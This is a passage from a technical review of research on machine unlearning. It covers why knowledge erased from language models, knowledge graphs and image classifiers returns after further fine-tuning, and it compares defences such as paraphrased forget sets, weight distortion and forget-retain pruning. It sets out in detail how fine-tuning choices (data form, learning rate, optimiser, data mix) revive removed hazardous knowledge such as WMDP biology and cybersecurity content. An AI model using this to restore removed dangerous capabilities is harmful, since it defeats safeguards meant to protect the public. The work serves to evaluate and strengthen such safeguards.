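| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Facts about famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

BLUR cautiously concludes that recovery "seems to be correlated with the relevance of the relearn text". Even that doesn't fit the last row of the table very well, where the middle set, about car brands, restored slightly more than text about films and celebrities.

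### The same comparison with equal training

Yoon and colleagues say BLUR makes a stronger claim, that topic is the dominant factor, and they dispute it on two grounds. First, the training sets differed in size, and each model trained for one pass, so a larger set meant more updates. Second, recovery tends to peak partway through training, so a single measurement at the end of a pass can miss the peak for one set and catch it for another.

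They repeated the experiments with GA and NPO, giving every set within a task the same number of steps (30 for Harry Potter, 9 for WMDP and 4 for famous people). They tested the model after every step and reported the best result. The high-relevance sets lost most of their advantage. The middle sets often restored nearly as much, and on Harry Potter even the filler text restored about as much as the other two sets.

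Unequal size can't explain the whole original ranking. On WMDP, BLUR gave the high and middle sets the same number of updates, so only the timing of the measurement could account for the gap between them. In the repeat with NPO, the middle set was ahead after two steps. Reporting the best step is also better suited to measuring the risk from an attacker, who can stop whenever the answers look best, than the risk from a developer who fine-tunes for another purpose. The developer will stop when the new task is done, and the score at that point may be lower.

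### Ten authors and two training sets

The repeat weakened the case that shared topic brings knowledge back, but it did not establish another explanation. To establish one, Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, which BLUR had left out of its fine-tuning tests because relevance is hard to grade when every fact is invented. They made a Llama-2-7b-chat model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors unlearn ten of them. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name.

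They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets. The same-author set contained the other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The same-form set contained full-name questions about different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. Training on the same-author set is direct relearning, and training on the same-form set is retain-only fine-tuning. One would normally expect direct relearning to restore more.

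To measure form, they used edit distance:

similarity(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length in characters. Turning "Who wrote Emma?" into "Who wrote Ulysses?" takes 7 edits, and the longer sentence has 18 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 7/18, or 0.61. "Is Emma sad?" is about the same book as "Who wrote Emma?", but turning one into the other takes 12 edits and the longer sentence has 15 characters, so the similarity is only 0.20.

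Averaged over all pairs of sentences, the same-form set scored 0.4513 against the target questions and the same-author set scored 0.2349. Lorem Ipsum, which is meaningless text, scored about 0.18 against the forgotten material in the BLUR tasks, not far below the same-author set. The same-form set also scored much higher than the same-author set on two measures based on grammar instead of spelling.

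An answer counted as recovered only if it contained the author's exact full name. After 50 steps of GA, the model gave none of the names. Training on the same-author set never brought any back, however long it continued, but the same-form set restored names after a few updates. The same-form set also restored more names than the same-author set after NPO and after SCRUB. SCRUB alternately trains the model to match its original outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set. It had suppressed the names soonest, yet same-form training brought all of them back.

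In one series of measurements, same-form training had restored 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. Training on the same-author set restored none throughout. A retrained reference model also produced none of the names after training on either set, so the new data cannot have taught them.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, confirm on other models that training on data about other authors alone can bring forgotten knowledge back. They measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model needs less of an answer's opening to complete the rest exactly. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on the retained authors raised extraction strength from 0.086 to 0.284 after GA and from 0.105 to 0.412 after RMU, while the retained reference stayed near 0.06. After GA, training on the forgotten data raised it to only 0.153. However, retain-set training also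 repaired general damage from GA, raising the model's overall utility from 0.199 to 0.598. The retain set also mixes many kinds of question, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sentence form.

The same-author set also had a disadvantage unrelated to sentence form. Its questions name the author and ask for a detail, whereas the target questions give details and ask for the name. A model that learns a fact in one direction may fail to use it in the other, as the retrained reference did here. Yoon and colleagues could not have removed this disadvantage, because any question about these authors that asked for the name would reveal the answer.

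### Suppressing the sentence but keeping the name

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability that it gives the name in TOFU's usual kind of sentence is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(opening | question) × P(name | question and opening)

The opening is the stock phrase before the name, such as "The author's full name is". The probability of the answer is the probability of the opening times the probability of the name given the opening, so unlearning can make the answer unlikely by lowering either one. If it cuts the first from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model will give the answer less than 1% of the time and appear to have forgotten it, but any training that restores the opening will bring the answer back to 90%.

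Yoon and colleagues found something close to this. During unlearning, the loss on the stock phrasing grew faster than the loss on the names. When they supplied the opening and let the unlearned model continue, it gave the correct name about 90% of the time, even where it had stopped answering the plain question. They did no further training for this test, so the names must still have been in the weights. In terms of the earlier toy model, unlearning had reduced access but left storage largely intact.

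The same-form set contains many such openings, and training on it restores them. Its gradient was also much more closely aligned with the target answers' gradient than the same-author set's was, so by the first-order formula, training on it should lower the loss on those answers. But that loss covers every token of the answer, including the stock phrase, so the alignment alone does not show that the names become more likely. The test with supplied openings is better evidence of whether they do.

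Chen and colleagues make a related argument about individual weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weight if that input is zero throughout the new data. Sentences of the same form plausibly activate many of the same inputs, so training on one author's name could undo changes that affected another's.

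The "Anthony Mark" experiment shows that the second factor can recover as well. Its test prompts already ended in "Anthony", so the model didn't have to produce that name itself. As retraining made "Anthony" more likely, "Mark" also became more likely after it, even though the new data never contained "Mark".

### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning concentrates on a repeated phrase, varying the phrase should make it act on the name. Yoon and colleagues call this defence syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in several ways, discarded any version that changed the meaning or was too similar to another, and used the remaining questions for unlearning. One version asks who was born in Kuwait City on a certain day and "would later become a known author". In their published examples, the answers keep their original wording. Similarity between the same-form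 set and the unlearning questions fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

With GA, the model now forgot the names in fewer steps. After 50 unlearning steps, same-form training never brought back any name. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer helped much either. Given that opening, the model completed the name 30% of the time after 25 unlearning steps and never at the later checkpoints. Losses on the phrase and the name rose at similar rates. Paraphrases by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, worked nearly as well as those by GPT-4o.

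This result also shows that the ability to produce a name from birth details is not enough to explain the earlier recovery. The fine-tuning data still gave birth details and asked for names, but the names stayed forgotten when unlearning had used varied wordings. Some of the improvement may still come from the deeper forgetting that varied questions produced.

Faster forgetting did less damage to other knowledge, as the averages of three standard TOFU utility scores show.

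| Questions used for unlearning | Real authors | World facts | Retained invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Varied wording | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The average score for the retained authors nearly doubled, but it started very low. The component that measures the probability the model gives to correct answers rose only from 0.004 to 0.060. The model had lost much of what it was supposed to keep, so paraphrasing made GA less destructive but still not practical.

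The fine-tuning test was also a fairly easy one for the defence to pass. It used the original question form, and the new unlearning questions had deliberately been worded differently. A harder test would be to train on name questions in many different forms, as someone who knew about the defence could do. The utility scores measure what the model already knows, so they don't show its plasticity, meaning how well it can learn a new task.

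### How far the result extends beyond TOFU

An effect of sentence form is unusually easy to find in TOFU's invented biographies, because many of the questions and answers repeat the same phrases. A well-known fact, by contrast, appears in many different wordings in a model's original training data. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models unlearn facts more effectively if they first learned them from several paraphrases, a result that held across two unlearning algorithms and four combinations of dataset and model. TOFU may therefore exaggerate how much real knowledge depends on a single phrase.

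Paraphrasing may also matter less with other methods. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) tested RMU and NPO with rewritten forget data and found that unlearning remained effective, apparently because it depends more on meaning than on exact wording. This result concerns forgetting, not recovery after fine-tuning, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning generally targets surface form.

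Yoon and colleagues tested two cases with knowledge from original training. In the first, Llama-2-7b unlearned Harry Potter trivia with GA. Fine-tuning on paragraphs about Harry Potter then restored little, although the paragraphs contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored a great deal. But scores sometimes exceeded those of the original model, so revived knowledge can't be the only explanation. The question-and-answer format probably also taught the model to answer trivia better.

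This appears to conflict with the first Harry Potter experiment, in which paragraphs about the characters did bring back forgotten text. In that experiment the model had to continue forgotten prose, whereas here it had to answer short questions. Recovery may depend on the fine-tuning text having the same form as the test, but neither experiment was designed to check this.

The second case used paragraphs from a biochemistry review that Zephyr-7B had unlearned. Training on a version of them with the key terms replaced by nonsense restored almost all the knowledge in about 24 steps, far more than training on nonsense questions modelled on the test did. But the altered paragraphs still mention ACE, the enzyme the review is about, so they share the review's topic as well as its sentence form. The test also had only five questions.

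The similarity scores for BLUR are the weakest part of the argument. Yoon and colleagues use them to explain why filler text restored as much Harry Potter trivia as text about Harry did, since the three sets had similar scores (0.1894, 0.1767 and 0.1818). But all three scores are below the 0.2349 of the same-author set, which restored no names after 50 steps of GA. If text with such low similarity can restore trivia, something other than sentence form must account for much of the recovery.

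The six-task experiment with RMU also counts against a general rule that form determines what returns, since tasks of very different forms restored almost the same amount of biology knowledge. Deeb and Roger's results fit this explanation better, because their questions shared a multiple-choice format across subjects. The evidence shows that form can decide whether a TOFU name returns and that a shared topic is often unnecessary, but not that form is the main cause in every case.

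### Facts without sentences

Knowledge graphs store facts without sentences. Each fact is a triple of two entities and a relation, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) examined models that give every entity and relation its own vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest, TransE, a triple counts as plausible if the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's vector. Even with no sentences to paraphrase, forgotten facts returned when the model trained on other true facts.

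The retrained reference behaves differently here. In TOFU it regained no names, because an invented name can't be worked out from other authors' biographies. Facts in a graph help to predict one another, so even a model that never saw the forgotten facts can partly infer them. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract that recovery:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model's score − rise in the retrained reference's score

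The score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct entity in the model's list of candidates. In one run with GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method, the score on forgotten facts started at 0.229 and rose by 0.0875. The reference, a model without the facts, started at 0.224 and rose by 0.0381 after the same training. Leakage is the difference between the two rises, 0.0494. The other 0.0381, about 44% of the apparent return, can be gained without having known the facts.

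To find where the knowledge returned, they copied one group of vectors at a time from the further-trained model into the version from before that training. Copying the vectors of the entities in the forgotten facts reproduced between 95% and 105% of the rise. Copying the relation vectors reproduced at most 5.4% in the unlearned models. In a graph, entities are the closest match to a shared topic, and a relation such as "born in" is the closest to a shared sentence form, so shared topic seems to matter more here. But Fazel and colleagues define the task so that unlearning changes only entity vectors, which leaves little for later training to undo in the relations.

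In both settings, later training repaired something that unlearning had disturbed and that was also needed to fit the new data. In TOFU, this was largely the opening of a sentence. In the graph, it was the entity vectors. Moving them to hide one fact also makes other true facts about the same entity less plausible. When further training makes those facts plausible again, it moves the vectors back, and the hidden fact returns.

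Their defence, kernel-anticipated unlearning (KAU), tries to predict this repair. At each step it samples true facts on which a user might train next and calculates how they would shift the model. It then penalises a forgotten fact if it looks plausible either now or after the predicted shift. In its basic form, the shift is

Δθ = −Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + σI)⁻¹r

Each row of Φ is the gradient of one sampled fact's score, r is the vector of how much unlearning has worsened those scores, I is the identity matrix, and the positive number σ accounts for training that stops before the repair is complete. The matrix ΦΦᵀ, called the tangent kernel, contains the inner products of the facts' gradients, which also appear in the first-order formula. The calculation is manageable because each fact involves only three vectors, whereas a fact in a large language model has no such short list of weights.

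Fazel and colleagues tested each method under the training conditions that made it leak most. With TransE, KAU's leakage was 0.022 on one graph and 0.021 on another, compared with 0.044 and 0.052 for GraphDPO, and KAU preserved more of the retained facts on both. Omitting the predicted shift more than doubled leakage at a similar depth of forgetting. KAU's remaining leakage on the first graph still equalled 37.5% of the knowledge that retraining would have removed. On the second, larger graph, KAU took 13 seconds and full retraining four minutes, so a developer with a graph of that size could retrain instead.

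## Image classifiers that recover forgotten examples from the remaining data

A small image classifier takes about three hours to train on a single graphics card, so it is practical to retrain one as a reference. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used such classifiers to test retain-only fine-tuning. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, although the fine-tuning data contained none of them. The retrained reference stayed at about 50%.

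### Five hundred unusual images

The main experiment used ResNet-18, a standard network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplane pictures. In a second version, it was 500 pictures from all ten classes.

A classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane whether or not it has seen that particular picture, so unlearning the picture makes no visible difference. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical or random pictures to unlearn, the retrained reference labelled almost all of them correctly before any fine-tuning, which left nothing to recover. They therefore used published typicality scores to pick the least typical aeroplanes. The reference got fewer than half of these right, whereas the original network had learned practically all of them, so the original must have memorised many of them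 individually.

They ran nine unlearning methods for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned each network on the retain set for 10 epochs. Three methods did especially badly. Each had brought accuracy down to near the reference, but fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that drop. One was SCRUB, which had also failed to keep TOFU's names forgotten. Another was Circuit Breakers, which turns the internal activations on forgotten images away from their original direction. The third was Random Relabeling, which gives every forgotten image a new random label at each training step.

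Siddiqui and colleagues also tried adding 10 or 100 forgotten images to the fine-tuning data and testing on the remaining forgotten images. With the aeroplanes, this raised the reference's accuracy slightly. With pictures from all ten classes, the reference's accuracy stayed very low, while several unlearned networks again came close to 100%.

### What the control rules out

The unlearned networks' extra accuracy must come from their earlier training on the forgotten images. Fine-tuning on the 4,500 aeroplanes still in the retain set could not have simply made them better at recognising aeroplanes, because the reference had trained on the same pictures from the same starting weights and did not improve after the same fine-tuning.

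This conclusion is clean because the forget set is an exact list of pictures, each with one correct label. It would be hard to draw for a language model, which may infer a fact that was not in its training data and whose score can depend on how a question is worded.

When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with CIFAR-10's test images, which the network had never seen, fine-tuning still recovered the images that SCRUB had made it forget, though somewhat less completely. The original weights fit the retain set very well, so training on it may move the network back toward them more directly than training on new images does.

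A common privacy test did not predict this recovery. In a membership inference attack, an outsider tries to tell from a network's behaviour whether a picture was in its training data. A simple version of the attack was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, compared with 52.2% for the reference and 50% for guessing. A more elaborate attack might do better.

The effect is probably too large to be due to chance, but Siddiqui and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The result also doesn't extend to every model and dataset. *UNO* (2025) applied the same control to image generators, using direct relearning on 20 examples. Every unlearned generator produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained reference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

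### Distance and straight lines between models

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable networks had hardly moved. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ_u the weights after unlearning. The L2 distance between them is

‖θ_u − θ₀‖ = √( sum over all weights k of (θ_u,k − θ₀,k)² )

Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, which held up better, had produced larger distances than the methods that failed worst. Both fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights, so the model gradually loses whatever the retain set doesn't maintain. Without the shrinking, the same fine-tuning failed to unlearn the images at all.

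Linear mode connectivity, the other property they examined, concerns the straight line between two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ_u, for t from 0 to 1

At t = 0.5, for example, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, give the usual condition for two models to be connected, which is that for every t

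L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)·L(θ₀) + t·L(θ_u)

A stretch where the loss rises above this limit is a barrier. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the line and found a barrier between the original network and the retrained reference. They also found barriers between the original and the networks unlearned with Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, but none for SCRUB. A network with no barrier between it and the original can return to the original under ordinary training, because the loss doesn't get worse along the way.

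Cheng and Amiri followed the same kind of line in language models that had unlearned MUSE's texts. Along much of the line, the model behaved like the original, and strong forgetting began only after the weights passed some threshold. If that holds generally, later training may need to move the weights only a short way back to restore the knowledge.

Distance was the better of the two predictors in the image experiments, but it isn't enough to show forgetting. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs, so a network can be far from the original and still retain everything it learned.

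### Pushing the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues built three defences on these findings. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set:

start from θ = θ₀ + e, with each entry of e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, then minimise L_retain(θ)

With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. With a positive number λ to set the strength of the reward, it minimises

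L_retain(θ) − λ·‖θ − θ₀‖

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) tries to raise a barrier by making the network halfway to the original perform badly on all the training data:

L_retain(θ) − 0.001·L_all((θ + θ₀)/2)

It drops the second term whenever the halfway loss exceeds 50, since the network could otherwise lower the total without limit.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted retain-only fine-tuning much better than the earlier methods on CIFAR-10. CBFT did worse there. It created a larger barrier than the others but stayed fairly close to the original model. It resisted well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Both CBFT and Weight Dist Reg added substantial resistance when used as a second stage after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. TAR, a method that rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training, added none.

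The published figures for different lengths of unlearning show both the gain and the price.

| Method | Epochs of unlearning | Forget accuracy before fine-tuning | Forget accuracy after | Test accuracy before fine-tuning | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
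| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

If the original accuracy on the forget set was 100%, the recovered share after 100 epochs was about 42% for Catastrophic Forgetting and 24% for Weight Distortion. Both methods stayed above the reference. Some of the rise probably came from the model recovering in general, since accuracy on new pictures also rose.

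A hundred epochs of unlearning took about two and a half hours, which saved little time over the three hours needed for retraining. Weight Distortion is worth considering because it gained most of its resistance in a single epoch. But after fine-tuning, the network given one epoch of Weight Distortion mislabelled 9.9% of new pictures, compared with 6.3% for the network given one epoch of Catastrophic Forgetting, which had barely changed it. Across all the methods, the most resistant had the lowest test accuracy.

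The defences also did not work equally well everywhere. Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on ResNet-34, a network almost twice as large, when Siddiqui and colleagues kept the old settings. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, its forget accuracy started at 84.4%, far above the reference's 67.5%, so it had not unlearned much. Retain-only fine-tuning then lowered its forget accuracy to 73.9% and the reference's to 63.5%, but raised SCRUB's from 85.7% to 93.4%.

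Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg never train on the forget set. They disturb the whole network and rely on the retain set to repair everything worth keeping. This is reasonable when the retain set is the other 49,500 training pictures, but a language model developer would need retain data covering everything the model should still know. A related method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly averages the current weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the network is effectively freshly initialised, and the method amounts to retraining from scratch.

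One experiment on language models fits the distance idea. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models so that a small classifier reading their activations couldn't distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones. In GPT-2 Medium, this cut an automated toxicity score from 0.281 to 0.116. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples then raised it to 0.169, undoing 32% of the reduction, compared with 43% for NPO. The new method changed the weights more than NPO did, but it also altered activations mainly at the toxic words, whereas NPO's changes were spread over the text. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences reduced the recovery. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples restored hardly any toxicity after any of the methods, so retain-only fine-tuning doesn't bring back every kind of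 unlearned behaviour.

### Why the place of an edit matters

Chen and colleagues object that a predictor based on distance gives high scores to models that have merely been damaged. They added random noise to the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until it was about as far from the original as a model they had deliberately unlearned (404 against 443). Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 58.3% to 56.2%. Retain-only fine-tuning then produced no recovery, because the noise had removed almost no knowledge. The predictor would still have rated this model as very resistant to recovery.

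The experiment is a fair criticism of distance as a predictor. It is less informative about Weight Distortion, which adds noise and then fine-tunes until the network works again. Chen and colleagues tested neither that method nor Weight Dist Reg.

Their alternative builds on the earlier point that a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. A linear layer takes inputs x_j, its input channels, and computes each output as a weighted sum:

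y_i = sum over j of W_ij · x_j

Changing the weight W_ij by a small amount changes y_i by x_j times that amount. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is therefore

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂y_i) · x_j

If a channel is inactive on all the fine-tuning data, this gradient is zero. Fine-tuning on only the retained data should therefore not undo an edit, however small, to a weight that is active only on forgotten material.

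In a simple example, a layer has two channels and one output, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights originally 1. A retained image activates only the first channel, so its input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. A forgotten image activates both, so its input is (1, 1) and the original output is 2. Unlearning should change the output for the forgotten image and keep the output for the retained one.

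| Edit | Distance moved | Output on retained material | Output on forgotten material | Forgotten output after retain-only fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set w₁ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Set w₁ to −4 | 5 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| Set w₂ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss ½(y − 1)² on retained material has gradient (y − 1)·(1, 0), so fine-tuning changes only w₁. It pulls w₁ back to 1 whether w₁ starts at 0 or at −4, and the forgotten output returns to 2. Moving w₁ five times as far therefore does not make the unlearning more resistant to fine-tuning. Setting w₂ to 0 is a smaller change than moving w₁ to −4, but fine-tuning cannot reverse it.

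In direct relearning, by contrast, the attacker trains on the forgotten input itself. Suppose w₂ is 0 and the forgotten input (1, 1) has the target 2. The gradient is (1 − 2)·(1, 1), or (−1, −1), so both weights rise. Training on the retained input as well keeps w₁ near 1, so w₂ must return to 1 to fit both targets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forgotten data reactivate the channels and weaken their argument.

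Even without forgotten data, fine-tuning a deep network changes its earlier layers, which can start to activate a channel that used to be silent. Most channels also respond to both forgotten and remaining data, in different proportions. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so a weight with a small gradient may still move nearly as far as the others.

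### Scoring and pruning the right weights

The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for forgotten material. Let x_j^f and x_j^r be the average strength of channel j on forgotten and retained text. For each original weight W_ij, Chen and colleagues compute

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / (x_j^r + ε)

R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / (x_j^f + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. F is large for weights that are important to forgotten material, and R for weights that are important to retained material. With D as the table of squared weight changes, the score is

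FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine measures how similar the patterns in two tables of numbers are, regardless of the magnitude of the numbers. In the two-channel layer, almost all of F falls on w₂ and all of R on w₁, so setting w₂ to 0 gives a FRAG of nearly 1. Both edits to w₁ give a FRAG of about −1, even though one is five times larger than the other.

Computing the score takes 25 seconds for a billion-parameter model, while the shortest fine-tuning test takes about half an hour. In hundredths, the noisy Qwen model scored 0.39 and the deliberately unlearned one scored 9.20.

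Chen and colleagues used the same idea to make that unlearned model. Forget-retain pruning (FRP) ranks the weights feeding each output by

S_ij = rank(F_ij) − β · rank(R_ij) + λ · rank(|W_ij|)

and sets the highest-scoring ones to zero, normally 3% of the weights in the feed-forward layers. Larger values get larger ranks. The last term favours large weights, because removing a weight that was already near zero would change little. The penalty β is meant to protect retained knowledge, but the advice on setting it is confusing. In the main TOFU results, a higher β goes with better-preserved utility, yet Chen and colleagues recommend keeping it at 0.05 or below where utility matters.

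The table gives their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over three sizes of forget set. A higher extraction strength again means more of the forgotten knowledge has come back. Selective Pruning is an older method that compares neurons' activity on forgotten and retained text to choose which whole neurons to remove. The last column combines direct relearning with training on the retain set.

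| Model | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After retain-only fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| GradDiff | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| FRP, gentler setting | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.195 |
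| FRP, stronger setting | 0.499 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 |

FRP did best in the last column. Against retain-only fine-tuning, where the gradient argument should hold best, it had little or no advantage over NPO, and NPO preserved far more utility. FRP compared better on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Its gentler setting had almost the same utility as NPO (0.494 and 0.487), and after fine-tuning on both sets, extraction strength was 0.201 for FRP and 0.331 for NPO. At matched utility on that model, RMU's extraction strength also rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's.

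On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP removed general knowledge along with cybersecurity knowledge. At the strongest setting, with β at zero, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell 15 points, from 58.3% to 42.9%, and MMLU fell 12 points, from 78.8% to 66.8%. Retain-only fine-tuning did not raise the cybersecurity score, but that score was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. RMU lowered MMLU by less than 1 point, but it lowered cybersecurity accuracy only to 47.9%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 55.2%, a recovered share of 70%.

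FRP had a better trade-off on Zephyr-7B, where it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 points and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.6% to 34.4%. After retain-only fine-tuning, the recovered share was 31%, compared with 88% for RMU. None of these tests measured plasticity.

### How well the scores predict recovery

To compare FRAG with distance, Chen and colleagues ranked 30 TOFU models by each score and by how much each model recovered after fine-tuning on both sets. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. They report −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Without the models they had made with FRP, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10.

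The second comparison matters because FRP selects weights by nearly the same formula that FRAG uses to score them. But the FRAG figure doesn't match the scores published for the individual models. Recalculating from those scores gives −0.10 for distance, as stated, and only about −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. Whatever the cause, judging by the individual scores, much of FRAG's advantage seems to come from the FRP models.

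FRAG is also poor at ranking methods that change nearly all the weights a little. GradDiff, NPO and RMU all score close to zero, although models unlearned with RMU recover far more than those unlearned with NPO. The score mostly separates these three methods from the pruned models, as Chen and colleagues partly concede. Connectivity, the other predictor from the image experiments, did even worse. None of the 42 TOFU models made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP had any barrier on the line to the original model, so connectivity could not distinguish the resistant models from the rest.

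### Recovery depends on how the fine-tuning is done

Fine-tuning settings unrelated to unlearning can make a fragile model look safe. Chen and colleagues tested a Llama-3.2-1B model that had an extraction strength of 0.035 after unlearning with RMU. They fine-tuned it for one epoch on the forget and retain sets together, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a learning rate of 0.000005, extraction strength rose only to 0.047, but at 0.00002 it reached 0.611. At 0.0001 it was 0.134, but the fine-tuning had also damaged the model, reducing its utility from 0.581 to 0.445.

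The optimiser made as much difference as the learning rate. At the highest of those learning rates, plain stochastic gradient descent restored nothing in any model, while Adagrad, which rescales each weight's steps, raised the RMU model to 0.597, so a developer who had tried only stochastic gradient descent would have wrongly concluded that RMU was permanent.

The choice of training data could also give a misleading result. At a learning rate of 0.00001, training on either the retain set or the forget set alone left the RMU model at about 0.04, while training on both raised it to 0.461.

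Models unlearned with FRP recovered less than those unlearned with RMU or NPO in all eight settings where fine-tuning restored a meaningful amount, but their resistance also weakened with longer training. After ten epochs on both sets, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. The retrained reference, which was learning the authors for the first time, reached only 0.365.

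## What fine-tuning undoes inside the network

Nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular fact in a large language model, so it is hard to see what later training does to them. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies networks small enough for their weights to be interpreted.

### Networks that store logical clauses

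Each of these networks takes a list of true-or-false inputs and should output "yes" if any of several clauses holds. A clause is a group of inputs that must all be true, for example inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer, where some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a clause and others suppress incorrect "yes" outputs. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as one piece of knowledge and erase one or two of them.

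They compared three methods. The first is gradient ascent on examples of the target clause. The second, task-vector erasure, trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. The third, distillation, trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original on the other clauses only. They chose settings at which the network missed every target example but still recognised the other clauses, then fine-tuned it for up to 60 epochs on the other clauses alone. The table gives the share of networks that again recognised at least 80% of the target examples.

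| Erasure method | Clauses with separate inputs | Clauses that share inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

GA and task-vector erasure barely changed the stored clauses. On a scale where 0 means two sets of weights point the same way and 1 means they are perpendicular, the weights after erasure were at most 0.017 from the originals. The distilled networks were at about 1 because they had learned their own encoding from scratch.

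The 80% criterion counts correct detections and ignores false alarms, so a network that had only become more likely to output "yes" would pass. The distilled networks are a rough control for this, because they had the same fine-tuning and almost never passed. But they also failed to learn the target clause in 60 epochs when the fine-tuning data mixed target examples with all the others, while the GA networks typically needed nine. Some of what looks like durable forgetting may therefore be slowness to learn any new clause.

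To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in each neuron's weights on a clause's inputs. Let d₀ be the change that would restore the original weights after erasure, and d_f the change that fine-tuning actually made. Then

parallel fraction = ‖part of d_f parallel to d₀‖ / ‖d_f‖

Suppose erasure lowered two weights by 0.2 each, so that d₀ = (0.2, 0.2). Fine-tuning that adds (0.1, 0.1) scores 1, and fine-tuning that adds (0.1, −0.1) scores 0. A change in a random direction would score about 0.4 on average for a clause with four inputs and 0.3 for one with eight. After training on other clauses, the target clause's average score was between 0.99 and 1.00 if it had been erased with task vectors, and at least 0.98 if it had been erased with GA. Fine-tuning therefore recovered the clause by moving the weights back along the direction of the erasure, not by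 random drift.

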